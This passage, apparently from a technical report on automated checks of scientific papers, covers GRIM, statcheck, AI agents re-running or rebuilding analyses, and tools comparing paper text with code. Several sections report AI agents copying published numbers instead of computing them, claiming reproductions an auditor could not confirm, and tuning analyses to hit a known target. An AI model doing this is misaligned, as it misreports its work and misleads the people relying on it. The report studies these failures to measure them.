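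GRIM, GRIMMER and DEBIT need no such threshold. If the sample size, type of data and rounding are as the program assumes, no honest data set could have produced the figures it flags. A false alarm therefore means one of these inputs was wrong or the program has a bug, and a person or a second program can look for the mistake. A check that flags improbable baseline tables can raise a false alarm even when every input is right.

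The difference also limits what a critic can claim from a GRIM failure. Brown and Heathers point out that authors normally calculate t from unrounded means, so recalculating it from the printed means often gives a slightly different value. If the recalculated t matches the reported one exactly and one of the means is impossible, they consider this a strong sign that someone invented the statistic. They may well be right, but an exact match can also happen by chance. A program can check by arithmetic whether the mean fits the sample size and reward the critic for that claim, but rewarding a claim of fabrication would require a judgment of how unlikely the match is.

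## Re-running and rebuilding the analysis

If the authors release their code and data, a program can repeat the analysis and compare its output with the published numbers. This tests whether the numbers came from that analysis, which arithmetic on the printed numbers cannot show. It works for regression coefficients, model accuracies and many other numbers that statcheck and GRIM can't test.

Running the invented paper's code would settle three points that the earlier checks left open: how many participants the unmentioned rule excludes, whether the t-test was one-tailed, and whether t is 1.80.

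### The procedure

Re-running an analysis takes five steps: obtain the code and data, restore the software environment, run the code, match each output to a reported number, and check whether the two agree within a stated tolerance.

Many papers can't be re-run directly because some of their materials are missing. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) used a language model to look for released materials in 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. It found code, data and trained model weights for 33% of them. Another 44% lacked weights, so anyone checking them would have to train the model again, and 13% lacked code.

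The software environment consists of the specific versions of programs and packages that the code depends on. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, found that archives often omit required packages or contain file paths that exist only on the authors' computer. Increasingly, the repairs needed to run the code are made by an AI agent, a language model that can open files, run commands and respond to error messages. A careless repair can change the result, so Alizadeh and colleagues told their agent to change the original code only when strictly necessary, document every fix, and save all output in a separate folder.

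A run may print hundreds of numbers, and a program that checks them must match each one to the right table cell. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, had a language model turn each published table into a grid with labelled rows and columns, then blanked out the values in a copy. The agent that repeats the analysis fills in the blank copy, and a program compares the two grids cell by cell. In 24 tables that the researchers checked by hand, the model made only small errors, all in tables printed sideways or spread over several pages. Units caused more trouble, and when the researchers looked informally at the largest mismatches, most came from differences of scale, such as a paper that reports dollars when its data are in cents.

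### How close is close enough

Kohler and colleagues grade each number by its percentage distance from the published one. A number within 2% gets an A, one within 20% gets a B, and one with the wrong sign gets an E. For regression coefficients, they also divide the difference by the published standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance from sample to sample.

A percentage rule can be too strict for one number in a table and too lenient for another. Suppose a paper reports a coefficient of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.05, and the new run gives 0.03. The coefficient is 50% off and gets a D, although the difference is only a fifth of a standard error. The paper also reports 10,000 participants, and the run finds 10,150. That number gets an A, although the 150 extra people are unexplained.

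*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) converts every result to Cohen's d, which for two groups is the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation. A reanalysis matches under the strict rule if its d is within 0.05 of the original, and under the broad rule if it is within 0.20. In the invented paper, a t of 1.80 corresponds to a d of about 0.48. The strict rule would accept reanalyses with p-values from about .11 down to just above .05. The broad rule would accept p-values from about .3 to about .01, so a match under it doesn't show whether the difference is significant.

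The tolerance can be much tighter when the authors' own code runs on their own data. Counts should match exactly, and most other numbers should match after rounding to the printed digits. Code that draws random numbers is an exception. Alizadeh and colleagues ran each paper's code three times by hand and dropped any result that changed between runs. One value from a figure came out as 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. A program could instead set the tolerance from the spread across several runs.

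The tolerance should also be set before anyone sees the output, because a researcher who has already seen it can always find a tolerance that it meets. Salunkhe and colleagues fix the target and the success criterion before any agent starts. For one paper, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a standard set of test images.

### Running, rebuilding and repeating

Researchers use the word "reproduction" for several tasks. They may run the authors' code on the original data, write new code from the paper's description of the analysis and run it on the same data, or repeat the whole study with new data. Kohler and colleagues call the last of these replication.

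Unlike repeating a study, re-running or rebuilding its analysis is a mechanical check of the paper. Both use the original data, so they should reproduce the published numbers if the code, text and tables are accurate. A repeated study involves new participants, and its result can differ by chance or because circumstances have changed, even if every number in the original paper is correct. A failed replication may be a good reason to doubt a conclusion, but it doesn't show that the paper contains an error.

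Re-running a paper's code and rebuilding its analysis from the text can give different verdicts. Suppose the exclusion rule in the invented paper removes one person in the first group who gave a rating of 2, and the other 27 ratings add up to 140. The paper's code then gives 140/27, which rounds to the reported 5.19. Someone who rebuilds the analysis from the text, which omits the rule, would keep all 28 people and get 142/28, or 5.07. The rebuild exposes the omission, while re-running the code does so only if someone also checks the number of participants. A rebuild can also expose a programming mistake, since new code is unlikely to repeat it. But a mismatch after a rebuild has many more innocent explanations than a mismatch after a re-run.

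### Agents that run the authors' code

The benchmark CORE-Bench introduced tests of this kind in 2024, when the best agent solved 19% of its hardest tasks. By 2026, Salunkhe and colleagues were describing the benchmark as effectively saturated.

Alizadeh and colleagues built a newer test from 54 social-science papers. They kept only results that matched the published ones in all three of their manual runs, and turned these into questions with a single answer, such as the value of a coefficient to three decimals. They added ten questions about results whose data are unavailable, where the right answer is "No Data". Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the 221 questions correctly, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1%. Claude Code got every question right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. Much of the gap came from the software environment.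 Claude Code got the code running every time, while Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the questions, often because it couldn't install a missing package or adapt a file path.

The researchers had already reproduced these results by hand, so a wrong answer is the agent's mistake rather than the paper's, and the error rate estimates how often such a check raises a false alarm. Claude Code got about 7% of reproducible results wrong, excluding the "No Data" questions. If 50 of 1,000 published results were wrong and the agent caught them all, it would also flag about 66 correct ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. The false-alarm rate might be lower for a check restricted to tables, because 93 of the 221 questions required reading a figure.

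Agents that can read a paper's reported results sometimes copy them, so a matching number is then poor evidence that the analysis produces it. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the paper itself to the materials, Claude Code's overall accuracy rose slightly, to 94.5%, but its accuracy on the "No Data" questions fell from 100% to 63.3%. It tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the data were missing. Codex's accuracy on these questions fell from 100% to 90%. The percentages are rough because there were only ten such questions, but Kohler and colleagues also found in early trials that agents with access to the published results often copied them.

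### Agents that rebuild the analysis

Kohler and colleagues prevented copying by isolating the agent. They took 48 papers in economics and political science that human researchers had already fully reproduced with the original code. A language model wrote a description of each paper's methods without any results. The agent received this description, the data and the blank tables, and had to write its own analysis without access to the paper or the original code. The researchers then scanned the logs for forbidden files and had a model look for results that the agent had typed in instead of computing.

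They tested seven combinations of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools. The best combination, GPT-5.4 in a scaffold called OpenCode, got the sign of 91% of coefficients right, and over 80% of its coefficients fell within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, the usual margin for chance. The worst got 75% of signs right, not far above the 68% from always guessing "positive". These figures cover only the cells that the agents filled in, which ranged from 66% to 90% of the total.

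Whole tables were harder, and even the best agent averaged an A or a B on only about 60% of the tables it produced. The original code reproduces the results in all 48 papers, so a program that treated every lower grade as proof of a wrong number in the paper would be mistaken each time. A lower grade might still mean that the paper described its method badly.

Holtdirk and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, the data and a one-sentence claim for each of 180 studies, again without the original code. They ran the model five times per study and averaged the effect sizes. The model produced a usable effect size for 169 studies. In 24% of these the average was within 0.05 of the published d, and in 50% it was within 0.20. The model's conclusion matched the original in 80%.

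Studies outside the 24% may still have correct numbers. For some studies, the original data were unavailable and the model analysed data from a replication, which cannot test the paper's own figures. A one-sentence claim also permits many reasonable analyses. Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the model with human analysts on 82 studies, most of them with the original data. The model came within 0.05 in 40% of these and the humans in 28%. This shows that competent people often miss a strict tolerance when they rebuild an analysis, but not that the model is the better analyst, because the humans were free to choose their own approach.

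Removing the methods section from the paper left the figure at 24%, and giving the model only the abstract lowered it to 22%. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the model mostly follows the claim and the structure of the data. If that is right, a mismatch in such a run is weak evidence that the methods section is wrong or incomplete, because the model may hardly have used it.

### Machine-learning papers

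The RECLAIM benchmark of Salunkhe and colleagues covers 100 NeurIPS papers. For each paper, they chose the cheapest reported experiment that still supports the central claim. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest overall of the four agents they tested, reproduced the target number in 41% of the papers with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights, and 12% of those without code. Muse Spark 1.2 did best on the papers without code, at 15%. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and stronger agents would probably do better.

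The agents in this benchmark can read the paper, so a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, audits their reports by tracing every number to the execution that produced it. It can also recompute the number from saved output. A number copied from the paper or typed into the code scores zero. The agents claimed success in 128 runs, but the auditor confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, and the auditor confirmed 10.

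The auditor is a language model, so its verdicts aren't purely mechanical. Its verdicts on whether a run had succeeded had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.82 against those of human graders. That is good enough to rank agents, but a training reward based on these verdicts would contain a fair number of wrong labels.

### What a failed run can mean

If the reproduced numbers don't match the paper's, the agent may have made a mistake, the software environment may have changed, the paper may leave out part of the method, or the reported result may be wrong. Only the last is an error in the result, though an incomplete description of the method can also be a flaw.

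In RECLAIM, most failures had little to do with the paper being reproduced. A language model labelled the main cause of 299 failed runs. In 46 the agent ran the wrong experiment, in 37 it measured the wrong released file, and in 63 it rewrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Other runs never produced a number. Five runs by MiniMax-M2.7 failed because some packages had no prebuilt version for the processors in the researchers' cluster. Another agent had the same problem on one paper and solved it by building the package from source.

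Only 76 of the 299 runs carried out the method faithfully and still missed the target. Even these runs don't show that the papers are wrong. No human had tried the experiments on the same cluster, so Salunkhe and colleagues could not separate the agents' mistakes from random variation and differences in hardware.

An incomplete text can cause a mismatch for one agent but not another. Kohler and colleagues describe a paper whose data record political parties as numbers, but whose text doesn't say which number stands for the Democrats. One agent assumed 100, while another correctly assumed 200 and got closer to the published results.

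To find the cause of a mismatch, Kohler and colleagues give an agent the original code, the new code and a list of the cells that differ, and the agent looks for the difference in the code that explains them. A language model then compares the original code with the paper, the paper with the extracted description of the methods, and that description with the new code. If the paper omits or contradicts something in the original code, the model attributes the mismatch to the paper. If the description was complete but the agent that wrote the new code didn't follow it, the model attributes the mismatch to that agent. Missing data and errors in the extracted description have their own categories.

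The largest share of mismatches was attributed to the papers and the second largest to the agents. Kohler and colleagues stress that a mismatch between text and code does not imply that the finding is wrong.

This method is much better at finding differences than at explaining them. Human reviewers confirmed that 49 of 53 reported differences were meaningful. They agreed with the stated cause for 33 of those 49, disagreed for 6 and were unsure about 10. When two reviewers judged the same 27 cases, they gave the same answer about the cause in only 13, mostly because one chose "unsure" more often. The attributed cause also depends on the model. Of 334 differences, GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% to the agent, and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 44.6%.

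This is a problem for training a critic, because a reward for finding a flaw depends on whether the paper is at fault. The method also needs the authors' code. If they haven't released any, the only option is to rebuild the analysis, and a program then has nothing to compare the new code with.

### Repeat runs and independent agents

Running the same agent again shows how much of a mismatch is noise. Kohler and colleagues ran two of their agents three times on 20 papers. More than 80% of the tables stayed within one grade across the runs. Individual coefficients were less stable, differing by more than 1.96 standard errors in 25% to 32% of comparisons between two runs. One mismatched coefficient from one rebuild is therefore poor evidence of an error.

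Different agents agree less often, with any two giving a paper the same grade in 33% to 55% of cases, depending on the pair. If several do agree, a random slip is unlikely to be the reason, but they may share a mistake. When a paper leaves a choice open, most agents may pick the same default and miss the published number in the same way. In the experiments of Holtdirk and colleagues, nine runs entered the result of a rank-based test, 15, as if it were a z-score, and all nine got an absurd effect size of about 40,000.

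The way a program combines runs also affects the verdict. Suppose four runs recover the published d exactly and a fifth is off by 0.3. The average is off by 0.06, so the study fails the strict rule of Holtdirk and colleagues, though it would pass a rule that counted matching runs.

Counting matches is reasonable because a match is usually more informative than a failure. Two analyses seldom agree to three decimals by luck, so if one run in five matches without cheating, that is good evidence that the data can yield the published result. Five failures could all come from one ambiguous sentence in the methods section.

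This holds only if the agent doesn't know the target. Otherwise it can use the extra runs to search for an analysis that fits. Alizadeh and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the code produces an effect of 0.12 with p = .08 and the paper reports 0.18 with p = .03. An agent told to match the paper could change the control variables or drop part of the sample until it got 0.18. When they gave agents a prompt that encouraged this kind of search, accuracy on the "No Data" questions fell to 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex.

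An alarm is probably most trustworthy when the authors' unmodified code, run several times in the environment they specified, gives the same wrong number each time. The agent then has few chances to make a mistake, and no one has to interpret the text.

### What a successful run leaves open

If re-running the released code on the released data gives exactly the published number, that is enough to reject a critic's claim that it doesn't. The number can still be wrong, because code that averages the wrong column will do so on every run, and fabricated data will give the same output each time.

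A successful rebuild is stronger evidence than a successful re-run, because new code probably doesn't contain the same programming mistake. But a rebuild uses the same data and usually the same design. In the invented paper, the groups could differ because they had different experimenters, and every correct analysis of the data would still find that difference. Reproducing a result also doesn't establish that the effect would appear in new data, as Holtdirk and colleagues point out.

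### What a run costs

During training, the critic in *PaperCritic* wrote about 10,700 reviews of 889 papers, so a reward that needs a fresh run for every review can take a lot of compute.

Reanalysis by humans is not feasible at this scale. Holtdirk and colleagues cite a project in which 507 analysts took several years to reanalyse 100 studies. They capped spending on each of their own model runs at $5, so five runs of one study cost at most $25. In Kohler and colleagues' experiments, the most accurate agent was also the slowest and most expensive.

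Salunkhe and colleagues report that runs on machine-learning papers cost an average of $12.21, 78% of it for GPU time, and that each confirmed reproduction cost $66. The average per run is low partly because failed runs usually stopped early, after using 29% of their computing budget. The largest budget was 96 hours on an H100 GPU. At their assumed rate of $2 per hour, a run that used all 96 hours would cost $192 in GPU time alone.

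At $12.21 per run, one run for each of the 10,700 reviews would cost about $130,000. One run for each of the 889 papers would cost about $11,000, and a program could use the stored output to score every later claim that the code doesn't reproduce a published number.

Stored output can't settle every claim. If a critic objects that the exclusion rule in the invented paper changes the conclusion, someone has to rerun the analysis without the rule. The environment is already set up by then, so rerunning a simple t-test takes almost no compute, but for a paper that trains a large model, it could take as much as the original experiment.

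## Tracing reported numbers to code and result files

Suppose the invented paper's code reproduces the printed mean of 5.19, the t of 1.80 and, because it uses a one-tailed test, the p-value of .039. But the code drops one participant under a rule that the text never mentions. With that person included, the difference between the groups is no longer significant, even in a one-tailed test. The only sign of the exclusion in the output is that it shows 53 degrees of freedom where the paper has 54.

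A successful run therefore doesn't show that the paper describes what the code does, or that each reported number comes from the experiment the paper attributes it to. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, makes a similar point about run trackers, the programs that record runs. Their records can confirm that a run is repeatable, but not that the paper describes the recorded settings or that a score comes from the data the paper names, so someone still has to compare the records with the paper.

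### What the text alone can show

Some tools look for contradictions inside a manuscript, without any code or data. The checks in *sciwrite-lint* show how few of these are mechanical.

| What the tool looks for | What decides |
|---|---|
| Citations with no bibliography entry, cross-references with no target, figures the text never refers to | A fixed rule |
| References that don't exist, contain wrong details or point to retracted papers | Database lookups, with approximate title matching if there is no identifier |
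| Numbers that contradict a table, percentages that don't add up to 100, totals that don't match their parts, sample sizes that change | A language model |
| Abstracts that the body contradicts, causal claims that the study design can't support, cited papers that don't support a claim | A language model |
| Figures that don't match their captions, the text or the tables | A language model, using another model's description of the figure |

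The tool's developer inserted 68 fake citations and broken cross-references into 30 papers, and the tool found 67 of them. This tests the tool's fixed rules, not its checks on numbers. Of 379 ordinary findings from the same papers, Claude Sonnet classified 14% as correct, 60% as false alarms and the rest as uncertain. Most of the false alarms came from a crude title search that the developer has since replaced, so the current false alarm rate may be much lower.

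None of these checks would find the exclusion rule in the invented paper, because the text reports 28 people per group throughout. The only sign of the rule in the text is the impossible mean that GRIM flagged.

### Comparing the paper with the code

To find the rule itself, a critic has to read both the paper and the code. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) measures how well language models do this. It counts as discrepancies only mismatches that change the scientific method. In a "difference", the code departs from the paper's description. In a "code omission", a step in the paper is missing from the code, and in a "paper omission", an important step in the code is missing from the paper. The definition excludes ordinary bugs, default settings that a user can change to match the paper, and routine details such as a small term that prevents division by zero.

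In one of their real cases, a paper defines a model's confidence on a question as the share of its sampled answers that are correct, but the code takes the maximum instead of the average. If one of ten sampled answers is correct, the code gives a confidence of 1 instead of 0.1.

The dataset contains 635 discrepancies, of which 92 are real. Baumgärtner and Gurevych found the real ones in two places:

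- They collected 10,636 issues, which are public comments and bug reports, from 1,890 code repositories on GitHub. A small model picked out 232 candidates, and the researchers kept 59 after reading them.
- They collected 171 papers that try to reproduce another paper. GPT-5 extracted 132 candidates, and the researchers kept 65.

Two models then checked the remaining cases against the paper and the code, and the researchers settled disagreements. This left 42 cases from GitHub and 50 from the reproduction papers. GPT-5 planted the other 543 discrepancies by making small changes to the code of 204 papers, typically removing about three lines and adding two.

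The real cases are discrepancies that somebody happened to notice and report, and nearly all are in computer science. Some of the repositories are reimplementations by other people, and a mismatch with their code isn't a fault in the paper.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. Another model decided whether any item matched the known discrepancy. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real discrepancies. The eight strongest models found more of the planted discrepancies (52.5% on average) than of the real ones (39.9%). The gap was largest for GPT-5 (70.0% against 41.3%), possibly because it had written the planted changes itself.

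Models miss paper omissions most often, and an undisclosed exclusion rule is a paper omission. Across real and planted cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 62.7% of code omissions, 56.4% of differences and 41.9% of paper omissions. Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest that code omissions are easier to find because a model can use the paper as a checklist and look for each step in the code. Checking the code against the paper is harder because code contains many details that no paper needs to mention, and the model has to decide which of them matter.

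Models also miss more discrepancies when inputs are long. GPT-5 found 77.5% of discrepancies when the relevant code came within the first 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and 50.7% when it came after the first 131,000. Without the paper, the eight strongest models still found 20.8% of the real discrepancies, either from descriptions in the repository or because they had seen the paper in training. Most models did worst on the newest papers, so 46.7% may be too high an estimate for a paper that no model has seen.

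The list of known discrepancies is also far from complete. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked by hand 224 model claims about 20 papers that matched nothing on the list, and judged 177 of them (79%) to be real discrepancies. A program that treated every claim missing from the list as false would be wrong about most of them.

### Searching in both directions

*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses several cooperating agents to address paper omissions. One agent lists claims from the paper, and another looks for each of them in the code. Then one agent lists notable steps in the code, and another looks for them in the paper.

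A simple version of this two-way search on GPT-5.4 raised recall on the 92 real discrepancies from 58.7% for a single agent to 75.0%. But precision fell from 91.5% to 74.2%, because the agents reported trivial code details and read specific claims into vague sentences of the paper. Dude adds a filter for trivial steps and up to two rounds in which the agents clarify what the paper specifies. It reached 80.4% recall (74 of the 92) and 93.7% precision. Its gain over a single agent was largest for paper omissions, averaging 28.5 percentage points across four models.

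This is a large improvement on 46.7%, but part of it comes from the newer model, and the two studies used different judges. The precision figure leaves out correct claims about discrepancies that aren't on the list. The real cases also come from public web pages that a newer model may have seen in training. A test on 20 recent conference papers gives some reassurance. Dude reported 45 valid discrepancies and 3 invalid ones, and the single agent reported 29 valid and 3 invalid, though the total number in those papers is unknown.

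In both studies, a language model decides whether text and code disagree, so the comparison isn't a mechanical check. But once a critic points to a line of code, a program can confirm much of the claim. In the invented paper, it can count the participants before and after the line that applies the exclusion rule, and rerun the analysis with that line disabled. A program can less easily confirm that the text never mentions the rule, because authors can describe an exclusion in many ways and may put the description in a supplement.

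### Where the wrong numbers come from

A paper can describe its code correctly and still report a number from the wrong experiment. *Beyond fabrication* examines how often this happens in papers by AI agents. It draws on a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. The release includes each agent's whole working folder, with code, logs and result files, whereas the outputs of the original runs are normally unavailable for papers by human authors.

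The benchmark's own judge, a language model, passed 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. Its verdicts on individual criteria suggest that the agents reported their work poorly rather than inventing results. Submissions failed 52% of the criteria on whether paper and code agree and 38% of those on whether numbers are traceable, but only 1% of those on values typed directly into the code. In a typical failure, the paper gives 400 passes over the training data and the logs show 320.

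The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. Of these, 158 came from the experiment the paper described, 47 appeared in the agent's files only as the result of something else, and 6 had no source in the files. After a correction for how the researchers drew the sample, about four in five unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong source.

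One paper reports a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that value belongs to the baseline. Another reports an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but in the result files 1.57 is the time a step took in seconds. Other papers report a standard deviation as a mean, or a single run's result as an average over several runs. A number missing from the result files isn't necessarily invented, since an agent may have quoted it from an earlier paper or calculated it while writing without saving it.

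The labels are fairly reliable. Two annotators from the research team agreed on 93.8% of the 48 results and settings they both labelled, although the first annotator had revised four labels that broke the written rules.

### Presence and provenance

The obvious automatic test is to search the files for the reported number. A match shows that the number appears somewhere in them, but not that it is the result of the experiment the paper attributes it to.

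The presence test accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 87% in another. The folders contain so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. When the researchers deliberately changed the last digits of reported numbers, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the folders.

The study's own checker uses the words around a number to check where the number came from. It doesn't use a language model, and it always returns the same result for the same files.

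1. It extracts every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, if the number has at least two significant digits. It also stores the words around the number or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. It collects every number in the result files and logs, with the labels attached to it, such as a column header or the name of a field. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number typed there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it. It also sets aside large blocks of raw data.
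3. It looks for stored values that round to the reported number.
4. It scores each match by the words that the paper and the file share. If C is the set of words around the reported number and E is the set of words attached to the stored value, the score is |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|). Suppose C has ten words and E has four. Three shared words give a score of 0.29, and one shared word gives 0.09. The best match must score at least 0.12.
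5. It repeats the scoring for up to ten decoys, which are nearby values such as 5.17 and 5.21 for a reported 5.19. If a decoy scores as high as the real number, the match could easily be a coincidence.

A number is "certified" if it passes the last two steps, "unattributed" if its value is in the files but it fails either step, and "untraced" if no usable entry matches it.

In one example, a paper reports an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contain 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scores 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certifies the number. Another paper reports a result of 0.1000. That value matches 24 entries, but the highest-scoring one is a configuration setting at 0.11, and the checker leaves the number unattributed. The annotators agreed with the checker in both cases.

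Of the 211 labelled results, the checker certified 85, and the annotators had labelled 78 of these as traceable. That is a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). The researchers fixed the thresholds before labelling anything, so they could not have tuned them to the labels. The sample deliberately includes a larger share of certified results than the held-out papers as a whole, where the checker certifies only about 23%.

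Most of the protection against misattribution comes from the word score, which raises precision from 77% to 92%. The decoys don't improve precision further, but they reduce the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certifies from 18.9% to 1.3%, which would matter a great deal if an agent did invent numbers.

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the passage from the paper and the three best matches from the files. The model accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, compared with 49% for the checker, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. Of the 129 results that the researchers had not used for tuning, 52 were accepted by both methods, and 51 of those were traceable.

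Certification means only that a reported number was traced to the analysis. In the invented paper, the checker would probably certify the mean of 5.19 if an output file stored it under a name like "first_group_mean_rating", and the number does come from that analysis. But the checker would miss the exclusion rule. It would also miss the mismatch between 54 and 53 degrees of freedom, because it skips whole numbers.

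### "Not verified" is not "false"

The checker left 126 of the 211 labelled results uncertified, and 80 of these were traceable. A program that reported every uncertified number as an error would be wrong more often than right. Corrected for sampling, the traceable share of uncertified numbers was 57% in the held-out papers and 72% in the papers the researchers had used for development.

The checker failed to certify some traceable numbers for reasons that have little to do with whether they are right. The researchers examined 37 of these numbers. In 13 cases the checker had found the correct entry, but the score fell just short, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and the extra words diluted the overlap. In 18 cases another entry scored higher, often a log line or a field with a vague name. In the other six, neighbouring values in a dense table of results matched equally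 well.

"Untraced" is a better sign of trouble than "unattributed". Five labelled results had no match after the checker excluded raw data, and the annotators considered all five unsupported. But the sample is tiny and covers few of the 53 unsupported numbers. An unsupported number can also be correct if the agent took it from the literature or never saved it.

This means the checker can help refute a critic's objection but can't confirm one. If a critic objects that a number has no support in the files and the checker certifies that number, the objection is probably wrong. If the checker doesn't certify it, the objection remains unresolved, so its reward has to differ from the reward for a confirmed flaw.

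A critic can make its claim easier to confirm by naming the correct source. Suppose it objects that 0.9992 belongs to the baseline and points to a separate, lower entry for the proposed method. A program can read both entries and compare them with the printed number. This gives positive evidence of a mismatch, whereas a failed search may only mean that a field has a vague name. The program still relies on the labels in the file to tell the two methods apart.

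## Deciding whether a discrepancy is a flaw

Suppose the invented paper's methods section shows that both alarms about its printed numbers are false. Statcheck flagged the p-value of .039 because it treats every test as two-tailed, but the methods section states that the authors predicted a higher mean in the first group and ran a one-tailed test, for which .039 is correct. GRIM flagged the mean of 5.19 on the assumption that each of the 28 people gave one whole-number rating, but each person answered three questions and the authors averaged the answers, so the mean is possible (436/84 = 5.19).

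The arithmetic was right in both cases, but it rested on assumptions that did not hold for this paper. A critic that repeated either alarm would make a false claim, and a reward computed from the raw alarms would reinforce that error.

The paper still misreports the sample size behind this mean. Its code drops one participant under a rule that the text never mentions, which leaves 27 people. Their 81 answers to the three questions add up to 420, and 420/81 also rounds to 5.19, so the mean is possible with either 27 or 28 people. A critic would be wrong to call the mean impossible but right to call the sample size wrong, although GRIM doesn't support the second claim. A label therefore has to apply to a specific claim, because critics can make both true and false claims about one paper or even one number.

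A critic could also object that the authors chose a one-tailed test only after a two-tailed test gave a non-significant p-value. Statcheck can't settle that claim, but a preregistration, which is a plan that authors file before they collect data, might.

### Benign causes of a mismatch

The table lists the common innocent explanations for each check and the evidence that would establish them.

| Check | Benign cause | Evidence that settles it |
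|---|---|---|
| statcheck | One-tailed test | The paper declares it for this test, and half the two-tailed p-value matches the printed one |
| statcheck | p-value corrected for multiple tests | The paper names the correction and the number of tests, and applying it gives the printed value |
| statcheck | Corrected degrees of freedom | The paper gives the correction factor, and the p-value matches once the program applies it |
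| statcheck | Extraction error | The original page shows different characters from the ones the program read |
| GRIM | Scale with several questions | The methods section gives the number of questions, and the mean passes with it |
| GRIM | Missing answers | A table note or the data give a smaller sample for this variable, and the mean passes with it |
| GRIM | Answers that aren't whole numbers | The questionnaire or the data show that people could give fractions |
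| GRIM | Another rounding rule | The mean passes under that rule, and the paper's other means follow it too |
| Re-running | Random seed | The published value lies within the spread of runs with different seeds |
| Re-running | Software version | The code gives the published value in the version the authors used |
| Re-running | Restricted or incomplete data | Someone with access runs the code on the original data |

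A study that runs many tests will probably get a low p-value by chance. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the .05 threshold by the number of tests. Some authors keep the threshold and multiply the p-value instead, so a p of .01 in a set of three tests becomes .03. Statcheck flags the multiplied value because it no longer matches its test statistic.

The Greenhouse-Geisser and Huynh-Feldt corrections apply to studies that measure the same people several times. They shrink the degrees of freedom by a factor called epsilon. A mismatch arises when authors print the corrected p-value beside the uncorrected degrees of freedom.

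The direction of a mismatch can rule out explanations. A Bonferroni correction makes a p-value larger, so it can't explain a result that the paper reports as significant and statcheck recomputes as nonsignificant. Roughly six in seven of the gross inconsistencies in the large survey of psychology journals had this pattern. A one-tailed test can explain this pattern, but only if the printed p-value is half the recomputed one. If the difference goes against the authors' prediction, the one-tailed p-value is 1 − p/2, which would be about .96 in the invented paper. According to its manual, statcheck wrongly flags such results because it doesn't account for this case.

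A critic applying GRIM can't always tell from a paper whether participants could answer in fractions. Participants who may give away up to five dollars might well offer $1.50, but people estimating their distance from a live tarantula in inches will probably use whole numbers. Brown and Heathers had to guess in cases like these, and they note that only the data could show whether the tarantula estimates were whole numbers.

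Rounding can produce both innocent mismatches and small errors. If 37 people's ratings add up to 135, the mean is 3.649. Someone who cuts this off at two decimals instead of rounding would write 3.64, which GRIM flags. In one data set that Brown and Heathers obtained, the software rounded 8.4448 to 8.445 and the author then rounded that to 8.45, although the correct value is 8.44.

That last mean is wrong, if only by 0.01, so it is a flaw and not a benign discrepancy. Another author made a mistake by excluding several people from the analysis but not from the reported number of participants. This is also a flaw, though Brown and Heathers thought it needed no correction in the journal. Such trivial errors are easy to confuse with benign discrepancies because nobody would act on either. But a critic that points out a trivial error has made a true claim, and how much to reward that claim is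 a separate decision.

Data can differ from the published analysis for innocent reasons too. One research team told Brown and Heathers that, after computer crashes, the team had only an early version of its data. The impossible means disappeared after Brown and Heathers adjusted the sample sizes using the team's notes. A program that re-ran the analysis on the early version without the notes could easily have reported a mismatch as a flaw in the paper.

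### The dispute over statcheck

Researchers have argued about statcheck's false alarms since 2016, when a project began posting the program's results for about 50,000 psychology articles on PubPeer, a website for public comments on papers. The German Psychological Society's *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors and publishes the results* (2016) objected that nobody had asked the authors to check the flags before they were posted. It said that even if a flag proved false, the entry was hard to remove and had already damaged the author's reputation. The society wanted authors to have a chance to respond before results were posted, and it wanted researchers to stop using statcheck, even in scientific articles, until its error rates were clear.

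The society's main example came from Thomas Schmidt, a professor of experimental psychology. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), he argues that the program can't handle corrected p-values, so it is likely to flag authors who corrected their results properly.

The developers answered within days. Their *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016) points out that they had compared the program with manual checks and published its limitations. It adds that no known bug noticeably changed their estimates of how common inconsistencies are, and that no diagnostic tool is completely accurate. They also saw value in discussing errors publicly, because their private letters to authors had never led to a documented correction.

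A year later, the developers published detailed error rates in *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). Measured against manual coding, the program's sensitivity was 85.3% to 100% and its specificity was 96.0% to 100%, depending on the settings and on the definition of an error. Pleunes reprints the underlying counts, which cover the 685 results that both the program and the human coders found.

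| One-tailed option | Definition of an error | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed errors | Sensitivity | Specificity |
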